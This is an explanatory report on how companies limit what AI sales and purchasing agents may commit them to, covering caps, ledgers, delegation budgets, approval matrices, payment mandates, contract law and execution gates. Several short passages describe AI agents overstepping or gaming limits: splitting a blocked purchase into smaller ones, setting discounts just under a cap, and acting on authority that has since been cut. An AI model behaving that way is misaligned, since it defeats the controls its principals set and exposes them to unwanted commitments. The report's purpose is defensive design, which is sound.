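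Limits on clauses are the hardest to write down. The technology consultancy Thoughtworks proposes a list of forbidden clauses, such as unlimited liability or foreign arbitration, and software that scans each draft for them. But a counterparty can word unlimited liability in many ways, so a scanner may miss it. It is safer to let the agent agree only to the company's own standard terms and have it send every other draft to a person. A small supplier to a large retailer often can't insist on its own terms, so it will probably need the scanner, a lawyer or both.

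### Counting what is already open

On the morning of 3 March, the wholesaler has €38,000 of undelivered orders that its agent has accepted. The chair order is for €18,000.

- Per order: €18,000 is below €20,000, so it passes.
- In total: €38,000 + €18,000 = €56,000, which is below €60,000, so it passes.

That afternoon another customer orders desks for €6,000. The order is far below the per-order limit, but it would bring the total to €62,000, so the agent can't accept it without permission.

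The total comes from the obligation register. It is the sum of the prices of all orders the wholesaler still has to deliver. If the chairs are late, their €18,000 stays in the total.

A cap on open commitments counts only orders that the wholesaler has not yet delivered, so a wholesaler that ships every order the same day could sell €500,000 of furniture in a month without reaching a €60,000 cap. A monthly cap resets with the calendar, even if deliveries are piling up. *Provable Authority* (2026), which describes a protocol from the company ChainIT, gives an example of a monthly cap in which a purchasing agent may pay approved vendors up to $5,000 per payment and $25,000 per month. A company that worries about promising more than it can deliver needs the cap on open commitments, and it needs a monthly cap as well if it worries about how much a faulty agent could cost it before anybody notices.

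Either cap can fail if two orders arrive together. In ChainIT's example, two $4,000 payments arrive at the same moment, with $5,000 of the monthly limit left. If the system checks both against the $5,000 before it records either, both pass and the agent spends $8,000. ChainIT's ledger therefore checks and reserves the money in one indivisible step, so it checks the second payment against the remaining $1,000.

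Offers cause a similar problem. Suppose the agent has €38,000 open and sends three customers an offer for €18,000 each. If all three accept, the total is €92,000. The agent can prevent this by reserving the amount when it sends an offer, although offers nobody accepts then use up part of its limit. Or it can state in each offer that no order binds the wholesaler until the wholesaler confirms it.

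Reducing or withdrawing an agent's authority doesn't undo what the agent has already promised. In *TrustBound* (2026), a design for agents that make payments, suppose an agent has claimed a $300 allowance from a $500 trip budget. If the user then withdraws the allowance, the $300 stays reserved because the agent may already have spent it. Likewise, the wholesaler can cut its total limit from €60,000 to €50,000 on 4 March, but it still has €56,000 of furniture to deliver. The cut only stops new orders until enough deliveries have gone out. The *TrustBound* ledger also rejects negative amounts, which is sensible because an order for minus €10,000 would otherwise create €10,000 of extra room under the limit.

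### Stock, capacity and lead time

The agent could stay within both money limits and still sell chairs that the wholesaler can't deliver on time. Suppose the wholesaler has 260 chairs in its warehouse and owes 40 of them to other customers. That leaves 220, so it can promise 200 by 31 March and have 20 left. Another buyer then asks for 30 chairs by the same date, for €2,700. This order passes both money limits, since it would bring the total to only €58,700, but the wholesaler is ten chairs short. Its supplier has a six-week lead time, so the other ten can't arrive before 14 April.

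For a seller, limits on what its agent may promise probably matter more than limits on money. A buyer whose agent spends too much can usually still pay, even if it regrets the contract, but a seller whose agent promises more than the seller can deliver will break the contract, even if the order is small.

The same arithmetic works for services. If two technicians can each make six visits a day and the company has promised ten visits for Tuesday, its agent can promise two more. A promise to respond within four hours needs a more conservative calculation, because all twelve customers might call at nine in the morning.

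The agent also has to reserve the stock, since another agent may sell it a second later. *From Conversations to Commitments* (Eberhardt and Habiba, 2026) describes a design that does this for an airline that needs hotel rooms after a disrupted flight. No single hotel has enough rooms, so the airline's agent negotiates with three at once under one budget, and each hotel's agent must allocate rooms before it confirms. When Eberhardt and Habiba removed some of the checks and reservations from a small model of the design, the model produced failures. They haven't tested the design in a live booking system.

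When there isn't enough stock, the agent may be able to sell part of the order if the buyer finds partial delivery acceptable. *Agentic Commerce World* (2026), a simulated market for testing agents, includes a case in which a buyer wants four units at $90 and only three are available. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 checked the stock first and placed an order that allowed partial delivery. The system charged for three units and put the fourth on back order. This is one successful run, chosen as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often agents get this right.

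### Capability sets and delegation envelopes

Researchers have turned limits like these into formal rules that a program can apply. Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu (2026), in *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration*, give each agent i a set of capabilities Kᵢ. It covers the services the agent may call, the range of values it may send them and how often it may call. An action a requires certain capabilities, cap(a), and the system allows it only if

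cap(a) ⊆ Kᵢ

The agent must hold every capability that the action needs. The chair sale might need three: accepting orders of up to €20,000, reserving stock and agreeing to damages for delay. An agent with only the first two couldn't make the sale.

This rule suits the limit per order but is less suited to the €60,000 total, because whether the agent may accept a €6,000 order depends on what else is open. To enforce the total, the system needs a ledger or has to change the set after every order.

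An act within the agent's authority can still be a bad idea at the time. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) gives the example of a refund below the agent's limit. The company may still want a manager to approve it, or may have suspended refunds for the season.

The delegation envelope in *Toward a Science of Intent* tests meaning, evidence and procedure as well as permission. In the paper's example, an agent rebooks a business trip after a meeting moves. The agent may reserve a new fare on its own only if the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same, the fare is at most $200 higher, and the seat data is less than 15 minutes old.

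A program can't always be certain that an act passes all four tests, so the envelope also has a version that uses probabilities:

Pr(all four tests hold) ≥ α(R(a))

R(a) scores how serious the action is, and α is the confidence the company requires, which never falls as R(a) rises. Suppose the four tests are independent and the agent is 97% confident about each. Its confidence in all four is then 0.97⁴, or about 89%. If the company requires 80% for a €200 sample order and 95% for an €18,000 sale, the agent can send the samples but has to ask about the sale.

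The weak point is the 97% confidence estimate, because language models often misstate their confidence, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) note in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government. A threshold of 95% means little unless the company has compared the agent's past estimates with what happened. Ordinary software should settle any test it can. Checking whether €18,000 is below €20,000, for example, is arithmetic and doesn't need a probability. Neither Paduraru and colleagues nor *Toward a Science of Intent* reports experiments with their rules, so it is still unclear how well the rules work in practice.

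Companies may also want to vary an agent's authority over time, for example by lowering it after a mistake. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) proposes a fixed ceiling, B, which only the user can raise. Below it, the system may adjust the agent's active authority:

active authority = proposed authority ∩ B

The wholesaler could reduce its agent's limit from €20,000 to €5,000 after an update and restore it once the agent has passed some tests, but no test result could raise it to €25,000. The user's grant also lists the kinds of change to the agent that leave the grant in force. If the supplier makes any other kind of change, the system suspends the grant before the agent's next protected act, even if that act is within every limit. This seems wise for a sales agent, since the wholesaler chose €20,000 after watching a particular model at work.

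### Passing authority to other agents

An agent that handles sales may delegate work to other agents, such as one per region. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), written with the consultancy Capgemini, proposes limiting a sub-agent to the permissions that both it and the agent that called it hold. Bucci has a similar rule, that nobody can pass on more authority than they have. Under either rule, a regional agent can't accept a €25,000 order if the main agent's limit is €20,000.

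These rules don't limit the agents' combined authority. If the main agent gives each of three regional agents its full €60,000 authority, none of them exceeds the main agent's limit, but together they can commit the wholesaler to €180,000.

Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, close this gap with a conservation rule:

R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ ≤ R(parent)

The sub-agents' combined budgets can't exceed the parent's. With nothing open, the three regional agents could have €20,000 each. Once the wholesaler has €38,000 open, they have only €22,000 to share.

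Ye and Tan's budgets are for computing resources, such as tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), rather than contract value. They tested the rule on 50 research tasks, each split among three agents, and the system never allocated more than the total. One agent used 56,000 tokens on a budget of 40,000 before the system stopped it, because a system can count the tokens only after the model finishes its reply. A limit on prices can avoid this overshoot, since the agent knows the price before it accepts an order. Open-ended charges, such as a haulier's hourly rate, carry the same risk as tokens, so the agent should agree a maximum and reserve that amount.

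Tight budgets can also stop an agent before it has finished. In another of Ye and Tan's experiments, agents wrote and corrected code for 70 problems. Agents with tighter limits on tokens and attempts used 90% fewer tokens than those with looser limits, but solved 52.9% of the problems rather than 60.0%. The difference in success could be due to chance. Still, if a limit stops a wholesaler's agent halfway through booking transport, the buyer won't get the chairs.

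Fixed shares can also leave the northern agent with nothing while the southern agent has €15,000 to spare. Ye and Tan's scheme returns an agent's unused share to a common pool when the agent finishes. The wholesaler could also let all three agents draw on one ledger. Bucci argues against banning delegation altogether, because users then share passwords and the helper gets far more access than it needs.

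### Orders that pass every check

A buyer wants 250 chairs for €22,500, which is above the agent's limit per order, and sends two orders for €11,250 each. Each order is within that limit. If the wholesaler has only €20,000 open at the time, the two orders are also within the limit on the total. The buyer may have split the order because it has two offices, or because it wants to avoid a review by the wholesaler's staff.

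*Toward a Science of Intent* states the general rule that every step must be allowed, and so must the sequence as a whole. In one of its examples, an employee may draft and approve payments, but may not do both for the same payment. In the chair example, the wholesaler could add up all orders from one customer within seven days and compare the sum with €20,000. This would catch the two orders but miss a buyer that orders through two companies. It would also keep stopping a good customer that orders €8,000 of furniture every two days, so regular customers may need a higher combined limit.

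The agent can also split an order itself, without being told to get round the limit. If the system blocks a €25,000 purchase, the agent may try two smaller ones to finish its task.

Discounts need a different remedy, which is a second limit on the average discount over a month. Suppose the wholesaler lets its agent take up to 10% off the list price, and the agent gives everyone 9.9%. No sale breaks the limit, but on annual sales of €2 million at list price, the discounts cost €198,000. If the wholesaler expected an average discount of 3%, it had planned for €60,000. It meant 10% as the most it would ever accept, but the agent has made almost that much the usual discount. A limit on the monthly average would reveal this within weeks.

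Tests of negotiating agents can miss the problem too. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tests agents that bargain on behalf of individuals. It counts a breach of loyalty when an agent accepts terms worse than its principal's limit, and separately reports how far the terms beat the limit. An agent that always concedes almost as much as its limit allows could therefore have a perfect loyalty score, so a company choosing an agent should look at both numbers. The benchmark also forbids the agent to reveal the limit, sensibly, because a buyer that knows the limit is 10% will ask for 10%.

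### Authority that changes during a negotiation

Reid and colleagues describe a purchasing agent that has authority to spend up to $20,000 and checks this limit only once, at the start. While it negotiates, its company cuts the limit to $10,000, but the agent closes the deal relying on the old limit.

Programmers call this kind of error "time of check to time of use", where a program checks a fact and acts on it after the fact has changed. Bucci argues that it is the central weakness of delegated authority. An employee who hears that the budget has been cut will usually stop, while an agent carries on unless something makes it check again.

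The remedy is to check authority at the moment of commitment, using the principal's current records rather than a figure from earlier in the conversation. Sending a firm offer can be that moment. If the wholesaler's agent sends a firm offer on 1 March and the buyer accepts it on 3 March, the system should check authority before the offer goes out. If the limit is lowered on 2 March, the system also has to find the open offer and withdraw it, where the law still allows it.

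Reid and colleagues suggest a confirmation step before the final deal and a cooling-off period after it. Confirmation takes little effort if software does it. A cooling-off period requires the counterparty to agree to a right to cancel, and it may want something in return. Without that right, a deal above the agent's limit can still bind the principal if the counterparty had good reason to believe the agent had the authority.

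Even a last-second check of the limit leaves a small gap, since a manager may lower it just as the agent accepts. Bucci regards this race as unavoidable. A company can still make the outcome clear by sending limit changes and reservations through the same ledger, so that one always comes first.

The check also has to cover the right version of the deal. Eberhardt and Habiba note that a compliance review of one offer does not cover a revised offer, though the record may show that a review took place. If a manager approves the chair sale with damages capped at 10% and the buyer's next draft removes the cap, the agent needs a new approval. For a similar reason, the *TrustBound* service takes the amount from the authenticated checkout itself. If an agent submits a $200 checkout with a separate statement that the price is $1, the service rejects the payment.

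An agent's rules can go out of date, just as its figures can. In a worked example in *TRACE* (2026), an agent passes a $45,000 invoice after finding $127,500 left in the budget. But since October 2024 the company has required a procurement review, a legal review and normally three quotes for professional services above $25,000. The agent's written procedure is older than this rule and has no step for finding such rules. Checking the budget again just before payment would not have caught the mistake, so someone has to keep the list of checks up to date.

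### Approval matrices

Most large companies already use an approval matrix, a table showing who may approve what, to limit what their staff may commit them to. A vice-president may approve larger amounts than a manager, for example. According to the website *Authorization limits*, companies also set limits by contract length, type of customer and level of risk. An agent can have a row in the same table. However, small commitments can add up unnoticed under such a matrix. The website gives the example of charges for AI services that are each below the limit, so nobody sees the total until the end of the month. An agent that can place hundreds of orders a day makes this problem worse.

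The World Economic Forum and Thoughtworks have each proposed a version of the matrix for agents. The Forum's version has a profile for each use of an agent, which sorts the agent's acts into permitted, conditional and prohibited, names the people accountable, and sets dates and events that require a new authorization. Thoughtworks wants a named executive to answer for each agent, and a platform that pauses any negotiation above the agent's limit (its example is $10,000) until a supervisor signs off. The Forum drew on workshops and interviews, and Thoughtworks sells help with setting up such systems. Neither reports whether agents under its scheme break fewer limits, so their proposals, though informed, are not evidence that the approach works.

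Staff will sometimes approve a deal above the agent's limit, and companies have to decide what that approval does. In the ChainIT example, the agent, whose limit is $5,000, prepares a $50,000 payment to a new vendor. The payment can go ahead only if Jane, the employee who delegated the authority, and a second person both approve it. *Provable Compliance* (2026), ChainIT's companion paper, adds that when two people must approve, they must approve the identical transaction. The agent's limit stays the same, and its next payment faces the same check.

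Under Kaul and colleagues' stricter system, an approval can satisfy a requirement for review, but it can't validate an act outside the agent's authority. The wholesaler's manager would have to change that authority first or accept the €25,000 order personally. ChainIT's approach is more convenient, but the stricter rule makes it easier to see afterwards who had which powers. Both avoid the worst outcome, in which a single approval for one customer becomes the agent's new limit without anyone noticing.

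### Signed payment mandates

An approval matrix is internal, so a shop that receives an order from an agent can't see it. AP2, Google's Agent Payments Protocol, puts some of a buyer's limits into signed records called mandates, which other companies can verify. A Checkout Mandate covers the purchase, and a Payment Mandate covers the payment. Each can be open or closed. An open mandate states the buyer's conditions before specific goods are chosen, and a closed mandate authorizes one finalized purchase.

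If the buyer is present, they review and approve the final checkout. Otherwise, they approve the conditions in advance, and the agent assembles and approves the closed mandates on their behalf. In both cases, the verifier receives closed mandates, according to the AP2 specification.

The payments company Eco lists the conditions that version 0.2 supports. Purchase conditions specify the allowed merchants and acceptable items. Payment conditions specify a budget, allowed payees and payment methods, ranges for amounts and dates, and rules for repeat use. An open mandate also carries the agent's public key, which ties the mandate to that agent.

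The buyer of the chairs could use this to specify office chairs from the wholesaler, for at most €18,000, with payment in March. Nothing on Eco's list covers delivery by 31 March, damages for delay or any other clause of the contract. The mandates also limit only the buyer's side, and don't show whether the wholesaler has 200 chairs or whether its agent may sell them.

Someone still has to apply a signed limit. An August article in Fortune (2026) about a gap in Google's protocol argues that the check should happen at the point of payment. The retailer would compare each purchase with the user's signed rule, and a ban on buying would stop the sale even if the agent had full access to the account. Any authority the agent passed to another agent would stay within the original limit. This works well for a price cap on one purchase but less well for a monthly budget, because a retailer sees only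 its own sales. A bank or another party that sees all the payments has to keep the running total.

In UCP, a common standard for online shopping by agents, the AP2 mandates apply only if the merchant and the buyer's platform have both declared that they use them.

A valid mandate can still lead to a dispute. The law firm FBT Gibbons expects arguments over whether the buyer's permission covered the particular item, price, substitute or timing that the agent chose. Suppose the mandate allows "office chairs" up to €18,000, and the agent accepts a model without armrests because the usual one is out of stock. The signature is genuine and the price is within the limit, but the buyer may say it never agreed to those chairs. The buyer could have avoided this dispute by naming the model and ruling out substitutes, but the agent might then have bought no chairs.

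## When a limit binds the other party to the contract

The wholesaler's agent may accept orders of up to €20,000. Suppose the wholesaler put this limit only in the agent's instructions, and the agent accepts an order for desks worth €25,000. Even if a manager notices the next morning and wants to refuse delivery, the wholesaler will usually have to deliver the desks or pay damages, unless the customer knew or should have known about the limit.

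The argument for this result has four steps:

1. The agent's acceptance counts as the wholesaler's own act.
2. It counts even though nobody at the wholesaler read it.
3. A limit that the wholesaler kept to itself doesn't change what it appeared to agree to.
4. The customer didn't know about the limit and had no reason to suspect one.

All four hold for the desks, but each can fail on other facts.

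### Whose acceptance it was

Article 7 of the Model Law attributes the acceptance to whoever uses the agent to take orders. UNCITRAL's guide lists facts that help to identify this person, such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefits from the act. For the desks, these facts all point to the wholesaler. Article 7 also prevents the wholesaler from denying attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected.

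The facts can also support attributing an agent's actions to more than one person. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a developer that uses instructions the user never sees to make a shopping agent favour retailers who share revenue with the developer. The user deployed the agent and gets the goods, so the purchase is probably still the user's. But the developer controlled part of the choice, and the user may have a claim against it.

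Another difficult case is an employee who sets up an agent without permission. Article 7 attributes the agent's actions to a person but doesn't settle whether that person was acting for someone else. If a clerk uses an agent to order desks for the company, the order counts as the clerk's, and the ordinary rules on employees' authority determine whether the company has to pay.

A Chinese decision seems to contradict the first step, but it probably wouldn't help the wholesaler. In June 2025 a user surnamed Liang asked an AI platform's chatbot about universities, and it gave the wrong location for a main campus, insisted that it was right and offered 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) to prove it. The Hangzhou Internet Court held that such a promise did not express legal intent, according to Li (2026) in *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay*. That chatbot was answering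 questions about universities, so a user had little reason to think that its operator was offering bets, whereas the wholesaler deployed its agent to take orders.

### An acceptance that nobody read

American law settled the second step long before language models. According to Proskauer's *Contract law in the age of agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute. UETA calls a program that acts without human review an "electronic agent" and treats it as a tool. Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14*, which follows the model, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The intention needed for a contract comes from the people who programmed and used the machine.

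Section 14 also lets a person form a contract by dealing with a machine, if the person freely does something that they know, or have reason to know, will make the machine complete the deal. Other law determines the contract's terms. Section 14 has no rule for a machine that exceeds its owner's limit, so the customer can use it to reach only the third step.

Buyers face the same risk as sellers. The English law firm Cripps advises in *Artificial acceptance* that a user has to honour terms its AI accepts, even if the user never saw them, provided the vendor took reasonable steps to disclose the terms and they comply with the law.

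The Model Law has a rule similar to section 14, but it allows other grounds of invalidity. UNCITRAL's guide gives the example of a contract that requires a human to take part in an act. The parties can therefore remove the second step themselves, which is one of the more useful protections a principal can get.

### Two routes past a private limit

Lawyers have two explanations for why a private limit doesn't protect the wholesaler.

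The first borrows from the law of agency. Actual authority is the power the principal has given the agent, which for the wholesaler's agent stops at €20,000. Apparent authority is the power a third party reasonably believes the agent has, because of something the principal did. If the wholesaler puts an agent on its website under the heading "Place your order here", customers can reasonably believe that it may take their orders. McDermott Will & Emery's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024) applies this doctrine to chatbots by analogy, while accepting that a chatbot may not technically be an agent. Anything a company does to present the chatbot as an official channel makes the chatbot's words more likely to bind the company.

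The second route, DeMott's, treats the software as a tool, so its output counts as the output of whoever deployed it, like a price list that the wholesaler printed itself. A tool has no authority, so it can't exceed its authority by giving the wrong price. DeMott still thinks apparent authority could help to establish liability when a company presents a tool to outsiders as acting for it. Mik replies that anyone who accepts the tool argument doesn't need apparent authority. She also doubts that the doctrine fits, since it requires the third party to see two entities, a principal and an agent. Someone who shops through a bot on Amazon probably thinks of the bot as Amazon rather than as Amazon's agent.

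The desk order shows where these routes agree and where they may differ:

| Facts | Authority by analogy | Software as a tool |
|---|---|---|
| The customer doesn't know about the limit and the order looks ordinary | The sale stands | The sale stands |
| The wholesaler had told the customer that orders above €20,000 need a manager's approval | The sale fails, because the customer couldn't reasonably believe the agent had the power | The sale probably fails, but through the rules on mistake or on interpreting contracts |
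| Two agents conclude the sale and no person at either company sees it | Uncertain, because nobody formed a belief about the agent's authority | The sale stands |

Treating the agent as the wholesaler's tool seems to explain better than authority rules why the wholesaler owes the customer the desks. This approach fits the statutes and works even when the customer can't see that an agent is involved. Authority rules are clearer about what happens once the customer knows the agent's limit. Which approach courts will take is still uncertain. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* describes responsibility for AI agents in the United States as unsettled and predicts that courts will use several existing bodies of law.

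The tool argument covers only the software. The company that supplies and runs the software can be an agent in law. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court in California allowed a claim to proceed that a supplier of AI screening software had acted as an employer's agent.

### When the customer should have known

A customer can't rely on a deal that is obviously a mistake. Cases where the deal is merely generous are harder. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses a British shop whose chatbot gave a customer a code for 80% off. The owner cancelled the order, refunded the deposit and explained that the code wasn't valid. The paper applies apparent authority, so the result depends on whether a reasonable customer would have believed the offer. Shops sometimes sell old stock at 80% off, so a customer might reasonably believe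 the discount on a discontinued lamp but not on a made-to-order kitchen.

Article 8 of the Model Law deals with this directly, although states that enact the law may leave it out. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the customer can't rely on an automated act if two conditions are both met:

- the party behind the system could not reasonably have expected the act, and
- the customer knew, or should have known, that this party didn't expect it.

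Suppose the agent sells €90 chairs for €9 to a customer that paid full price for the same chairs last month. The wholesaler had no reason to expect that price and the customer should have realized this, so the customer probably can't enforce the sale. The €25,000 desk order is different because the price was normal and the wholesaler might have approved it if the agent had asked. While writing article 8, its drafters described an unexpected act as one that leads to a contract the party would have refused, or would have accepted only on fundamentally different terms.

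The first condition could cause trouble for companies that know their agents are unreliable. If the wholesaler's agent exceeded its limit twice in February, the wholesaler could reasonably have expected this to happen again in March. Article 8 might then not protect the wholesaler even from a customer that knew about the limit. Under the rules on apparent authority, the customer's knowledge would normally be enough to protect the wholesaler. The wholesaler could still rely on other law, such as the rules on mistake, or on a clause in its contract.

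UETA gives less help to the company that uses an electronic agent than to the individual who deals with it. Section 10 lets an individual undo a slip, such as typing 1,000 for 100, if the electronic agent gave them no chance to correct it. The individual must report the error promptly and return what they received without having benefited from it. The law of mistake generally governs errors made by the agent itself.

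### What courts have decided about chatbots

The best-known chatbot case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), concerns a wrong answer rather than an unauthorized contract. It was a small claim before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt needed to fly after his grandmother died, and Air Canada's chatbot told him he could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying his ticket. The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the real policy, which didn't allow claims after travel. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights, and Air Canada refused to reduce the fare.

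The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had carelessly given Moffatt false information, and he had lost money by reasonably relying on it. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. It awarded Moffatt $650.88, the difference between what he paid and what the flights would have cost at the reduced fare, plus interest and fees.

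The tribunal didn't decide whether the chatbot had authority to change the fare rules, or whether its answer became part of the contract. Air Canada also relied on the terms of its tariff but never produced them, so the tribunal couldn't test whether they could have protected the airline.

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, held a medical practice liable for misleading commercial statements its website chatbot made to consumers, and rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party. The ruling supports treating a chatbot's output as the company's own. But like *Moffatt*, the case concerned misleading information, so neither decision establishes that the wholesaler has to deliver €25,000 of desks.

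### Making the limit count outside the company

The simplest protection is to tell the customer about the limit before the agent accepts anything. The wholesaler could put this sentence on its order page and in every quotation: "Orders above €20,000 bind us only when a sales manager confirms them by email." A customer that reads it can't reasonably think the agent's acceptance of such an order is final.

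A wholesaler that puts notice of its limit on a separate legal page risks the response the tribunal gave in *Moffatt*, although that finding was about negligence. The correct policy was one click away, and the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a website against another. If the customer uses an agent too, the notice should also be in the data that agent reads.

The €20,000 limit is safer to publish than the agent's maximum discount, because a customer gains little from knowing it. The wholesaler can keep the maximum discount private by announcing that every discount needs a manager's confirmation, but its managers will then have more discounts to confirm.

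A clause requiring human confirmation works better than a notice because it is part of the contract. Regular customers can accept it once in a framework agreement. New customers need to see, before they order, that the agent's reply is only an acknowledgement and that a contract begins only with the manager's email. The wholesaler must then follow its own rule. If it ships five large orders without confirming them, a customer who received all five can argue that it has dropped the requirement, though another customer may not know about those orders.

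Credentials can give the same information to a machine. In October 2026, three leading British AI researchers wrote to the UK's minister for AI, recommending standards that would let an agent "prove whom it acts for and show the limits of its authority". Blycha and colleagues propose a system for this, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). A public register would link each agent to a legally responsible person or company. The agent would carry a credential stating its limits, and before an act went ahead, software on each side would check it against the rules.

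AULA also addresses authority that the principal has withdrawn. Withdrawal ends actual authority immediately, but apparent authority can continue until the other party learns of it. In *Drew v. Nunn*, an 1879 English case cited by Blycha and colleagues, a man had presented someone as his agent and then became insane, which ended the agent's actual authority. He still had to pay a trader who didn't know about his insanity.

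An AI agent can take many orders before a warning email arrives. Suppose the wholesaler withdraws its agent's authority at 10:00 and a customer's system receives notice at 10:04. An order accepted at 10:02 probably still binds the wholesaler, but one accepted at 10:06 probably doesn't. AULA would send the withdrawal directly to the customer's software, which would refuse further deals and record the time. The two companies could also agree that a withdrawal counts as notice from the moment it is recorded, and settle in advance who pays for orders accepted between withdrawal and notice.

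If a customer had agreed to check credentials, this would make it hard for the customer to claim it reasonably relied on one that failed the check. It might not affect a customer that never joined the scheme. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that legislation would have to determine whether a register entry counts as notice to outsiders. They also list testing the system as an open question, so for now a wholesaler would benefit more from a clear sentence on its order page.

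A cooling-off period helps with mistakes that get past these measures. The wholesaler could reserve the right to cancel any order above €20,000 within one business day. If the agent accepts the desk order on Tuesday, a manager has until the end of Wednesday to cancel it without the wholesaler owing damages. The customer can't safely resell the desks or turn down other suppliers until Thursday, so it may ask for a lower price in return. A customer that needs delivery the same day will probably refuse the term.

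### "Fine, go ahead": approvals in a chat channel

Suppose the agent does ask for permission. It posts in the sales team's chat that a customer wants €25,000 of desks, and a manager replies "fine, go ahead". Whether this reply binds anyone depends on who wrote it, what they approved and who received it.

The informality of a chat message doesn't usually stop it from committing a company. Under UETA, a message is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, and the other side can prove this in any manner, including by showing that a login or other security procedure worked. But a reply from a junior colleague doesn't give the agent authority that the colleague lacks, even if it was posted in an official channel.

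It is harder to establish what the manager approved, since "fine" doesn't show which version of the order it covers or whether it extends to later orders.

AULA sends the responsible person a complete description of the proposed act and the chain of authority behind it. If the person approves, the system carries out exactly that act and records the approval against their name. Raising the agent's limit requires a separate change to the instrument that sets it. A company can copy most of this without AULA. The agent could post a numbered summary with the customer, goods, price, delivery date and damages clause, and the order system could accept an approval only for that number. If any of the terms changed, the agent would need approval under a new number.

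An approval in the wholesaler's private chat does not satisfy a clause that requires confirmation to the customer, because the customer never received it. A shared chat carries the opposite risk, because the customer's buyer can read "fine, go ahead" and reasonably treat it as the wholesaler's confirmation. A clause that names the manager and requires an email from a particular address prevents most of these disputes.

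### What the principal can recover from its supplier

The wholesaler that delivered the desks at a loss may want to recover the money from its AI supplier. Its chances of doing so are usually poor, because it has to show that the supplier broke the contract to supply the agent, and most such contracts contain few promises about what the agent will do.

In the United Kingdom, the Supply of Goods and Services Act 1982 implies a duty to provide a service with reasonable care and skill. Contracts often replace this with "good industry practice". According to a Mondaq article on agentic AI contracts, both standards concern how the supplier built and maintained the agent. Good practice might include testing before release, starting with tightly restricted agents, logging incidents and telling users about known limitations. A supplier that did all this may have met its obligations even if the agent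 then ignored a €20,000 limit.

The AI supplier's customer also has to prove that the supplier's failure caused the loss, which is difficult when the system may behave differently each time it runs the same task. The contract may also require the customer to have a person review the agent's actions, and if nobody did, the supplier can cite that in its defence. Mondaq suggests that such clauses may be less secure for highly autonomous agents, because courts are reluctant to read a contract in a way that makes a party's main obligation meaningless.

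A customer who proves a breach may still recover little money. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) finds that many suppliers provide their software "as is", exclude lost profits and cap their liability at the fees the customer has paid. The excluded losses are often the ones an agent is likely to cause. If the wholesaler's agent sells 200 chairs at €60 instead of €90, the supplier will probably classify the €6,000 loss as lost profit. Indemnities (promises to cover specified claims) usually concern intellectual property, so they don't help if the buyer of the chairs sues.

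Mayer Brown's *The Risks And Disputes That May Arise In Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that is told to buy ten chairs at $100 each and instead buys one chair 1,000 times. The principal wanted to spend $1,000 and has spent $100,000. If the principal can resell the 990 extra chairs for half price, it loses $49,500. If its contract with the AI supplier caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees of $12,000, the principal still bears $37,500 even if it proves a breach, less anything its insurance covers.

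That is why Mayer Brown expects users to allege gross negligence, which is much more serious than an ordinary mistake and may let them recover more than the cap. The claim would be stronger if the supplier had released an agent with no protection against repeated orders, and weaker if the user had switched that protection off.

The principal might also have an argument against the chair seller. One order for a single chair gives the seller no reason for suspicion, but by the five-hundredth identical order in an hour, the seller arguably should have realized that the principal didn't intend this. Under article 8, the principal would still have to show that it couldn't reasonably have expected the loop. It is unclear at which order the seller should have stopped, and the principal would probably have to pay for at least the early ones.

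In another of Mayer Brown's examples, a company signs a three-year contract for an agent that manages customer relationships, but the agent keeps scheduling meetings wrongly and spamming contacts. The company may try to end the contract early because the product never did what the supplier promised. If the supplier replaces the underlying model with a weaker one, users may claim a breach of the duty of good faith, even if the contract doesn't mention updates.

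A large customer can negotiate better terms. Mondaq suggests a trial against agreed success criteria, a warranty based on expected behaviour, a higher cap and an indemnity that covers claims by the customer's own customers. A useful warranty for the wholesaler might be that the agent will never submit an order above a limit set in the supplier's control panel, because a breach of that promise is easier to prove than a lack of reasonable care.

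Morgan Lewis' *Contracts for AI Agent Development and Implementation (Part 2)* adds rights for the customer to use while the agent is running. The customer can suspend the agent immediately, even if the supplier disagrees, or require a new version to run alongside the old one, without affecting live decisions, until its performance has been checked. The supplier may also have to retrain a faulty model within a fixed time and keep audit logs. The wholesaler should insist on access to those logs, because without them it may be unable to show whether the agent ignored the limit or never received it.

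## Execution gates: checks made before an act takes effect

An execution gate sits between the agent and the tool that sends the acceptance, pays the invoice or releases the truck. It can stop the acceptance of a bad order before it goes out, whereas confirmation clauses and rights to cancel help the wholesaler after its agent has accepted the order.

### The parts of a gate

To specify a gate, a company must decide which act the gate intercepts, what evidence it uses, what rule it applies, which verdicts it can return, and what happens if the check malfunctions. *The Last Human Gate* (Canale, 2026) similarly defines corporate review checkpoints by their permitted evidence, policy version, mandate and acceptable output.

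Suppose the wholesaler has no chairs in stock and must buy all 200 from a manufacturer. Its agent should promise a delivery date only if the manufacturer has confirmed that it can supply them in time.

| Part | Delivery-date gate |
|---|---|
| Act | Any offer, acceptance or message that gives the buyer a delivery date |
| Evidence | The manufacturer's confirmation in the purchasing system, and a list of the chairs other orders have already reserved from it |
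| Rule | The model is right, the confirmation is still valid, at least 200 chairs are free, and they arrive at least three days before the promised date |
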